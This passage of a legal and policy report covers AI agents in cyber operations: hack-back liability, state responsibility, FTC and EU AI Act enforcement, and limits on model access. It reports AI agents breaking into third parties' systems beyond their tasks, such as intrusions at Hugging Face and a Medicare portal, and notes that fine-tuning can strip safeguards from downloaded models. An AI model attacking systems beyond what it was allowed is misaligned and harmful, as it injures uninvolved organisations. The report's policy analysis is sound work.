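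The CFAA has no exception for victims who hit back, and requesting a page isn't consent to damage. The defender can still argue that the text stayed on their own server until the attacker's software requested it and acted on it. No court appears to have ruled on the point. Text that only makes the agent stop or waste time is safer because it leaves the attacker's files and machine intact, but it still carries some risk, since the Act's definition of damage includes making a program unavailable. A criminal is unlikely to sue, so the practical danger is harming someone innocent, such as a testing firm whose agent an intruder has hijacked.

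Some US politicians have tried to legalise active defence. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which Representative Tom Graves introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have let victims who had first notified the FBI enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or to disrupt or monitor the attack. It would not have let them destroy other people's data. Neither version passed, and neither would have protected a defender from civil suits or from the laws of the country where the attacker's computer was.

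Supporters argue that police can't reach most foreign attackers and that victims are often the only people who can act quickly. Opponents reply that a victim in a hurry will struggle to find out who is responsible, and hijacked agents strengthen this objection.

A licence could limit who is allowed to strike. The Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act, introduced by Representative David Schweikert in August 2025, would let the president commission private operators against foreign cybercriminals, much as governments once licensed privateers at sea. Operators would have to post a bond, which would screen out amateurs and leave some money for innocent victims. But a licensed professional can still mistake a hijacked agent for one of the attacker's own, and the government would have to deal with such mistakes because it issued the licence.

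### When a state runs the agent

The usual guide to international law on cyber operations is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding work that legal experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre. Under its rules, a state is responsible for cyber operations by its own organs, such as its army, by private bodies that it empowers to exercise government authority, and by groups acting on its instructions or under its direction or control.

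A state also remains responsible when its officials exceed their orders. By analogy, an army would remain responsible if its agent chose the wrong target, because the army itself decided to use the agent. Responsibility is harder to judge when an agent is hijacked. The experts warn that an attack's origin in government systems isn't enough to attribute it to that government, since someone else may have taken control of those systems.

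The Medicare breach was the act of a private company, and nothing suggests that the US government directed it. A state may still have a duty of due diligence not to knowingly let others use its territory for operations that seriously harm another state's rights, though governments disagree about whether this duty is binding law. The breach would probably fall outside the duty, because the US government apparently didn't know about it and the harm was small.

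In armed conflict, attackers must distinguish military targets from civilian ones, take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify a target, and call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is civilian. A commander who releases an agent that nobody can recall would struggle to meet the last of these duties. The commander could argue that the law demands only what is feasible and that a strict list of targets is precaution enough, but that argument is only as convincing as the controls that hold the agent to the list. Most of the Tallinn Manual experts thought that data is not an "object" in the legal sense, though many other lawyers disagree. On the majority's view, an agent that erased civilian records without disabling anything might not have carried out an "attack" at all.

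*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), a collection edited by Liivoja and Väljataga, examines how international law applies to software that acts without human direction. Lawyers commonly hold that the legal duties stay with the people who plan and approve an operation. Governments could require a senior official to approve each high-risk operation after a written risk assessment, which would at least establish who made the decision.

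### Regulators in the United States and Europe

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can act without proving that anyone intended a break-in. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the agency is examining whether OpenAI, Anthropic and others engaged in unfair or deceptive practices. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the July intrusions. The FTC confirmed to CBS News that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for information (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the demands cover safety incidents, safeguards and marketing material. The marketing material could show what the companies promised.

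FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejects the idea that responsibility lies with the agent, which he compares to a tool that does what someone tells it to do. Mediafax's *SUA deschid o investigație majoră asupra OpenAI și Anthropic* reports his warning that developers could be liable if their agents attack others during security tests. The tool comparison is a good argument against blaming the software, but it doesn't fit the facts perfectly, because OpenAI hadn't told its agents to attack Hugging Face.

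The FTC's powers are also poorly suited to this case. An unfair practice must cause consumers substantial injury, but the known victims of the July intrusions were mainly organisations. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, though it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company violates that order. No findings appear to be public as of December 2026. Eight state attorneys general have separately sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws.

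AI companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September, pledging safety systems against major risks such as cyberattacks. The meeting produced no new regulation. A company would face no penalty just for ignoring the accord, but the FTC could treat a broken public promise as deception.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, but it doesn't require an independent audit. Its definition of a critical incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in like the one at the Medicare portal would probably not qualify.

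The European Commission has stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and have a dangerous one withdrawn from the market. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer could argue that this exemption covers an attack by an unreleased research model, the kind behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

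### Restricting access to the models

Developers can also limit who uses their most capable models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, relaxes some restrictions for defenders who verify their identity.

Zhuo and colleagues object that such limits fall apart once models spread. Restricted models can leak, and other developers can build equivalents. When a developer releases a model for download, it can no longer update the safeguards, and a user can remove them by training the model on a small set of examples. An attacker also doesn't need the best model. If an attempt costs $c$, succeeds with probability $q$ and earns $V$, the attacker profits on average whenever

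$$qV > c, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{c}{V}$$

If an attempt costs $168, the median for a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy range, and each victim yields $20,000, attacks are profitable on average when the success rate $q$ exceeds 0.84%. Restricting the best model may lower $q$, but a cheap open model can still exceed that rate against poorly defended targets.

Defenders lose useful tools. Hugging Face had to investigate its own breach with an open Chinese model because commercial models refused to help. Large companies are more likely to get onto a list of trusted users than small testing firms or volunteers who maintain widely used programs.

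The Australian government is less worried about this loss. In an advisory reported in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the Department of Home Affairs tells agencies that they don't need the most advanced models to stay protected and should fix long-neglected basics. That is sensible advice for an office with unpatched servers, but it doesn't help people who look for undiscovered flaws. In October 2026, Australia took several government websites offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find vulnerabilities in a popular programming language.

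This case also supports temporary limits, because the repairs would have helped much less if criminals had found the same flaws first. Defenders need the extra time more than attackers do. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that one person can deploy an automated attack with little infrastructure, while automated defence takes integration, checking and coordination across an organisation. The benefit of a restriction therefore depends roughly on how much defenders repair before an open model catches up, and a programme that admits only a few large companies wastes much of that time.

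Access limits would not have prevented the laboratory incidents of 2026 or the Medicare breach. Developers, an evaluation company working for them and a government institute ran those agents, and any list of trusted users would probably include them all.
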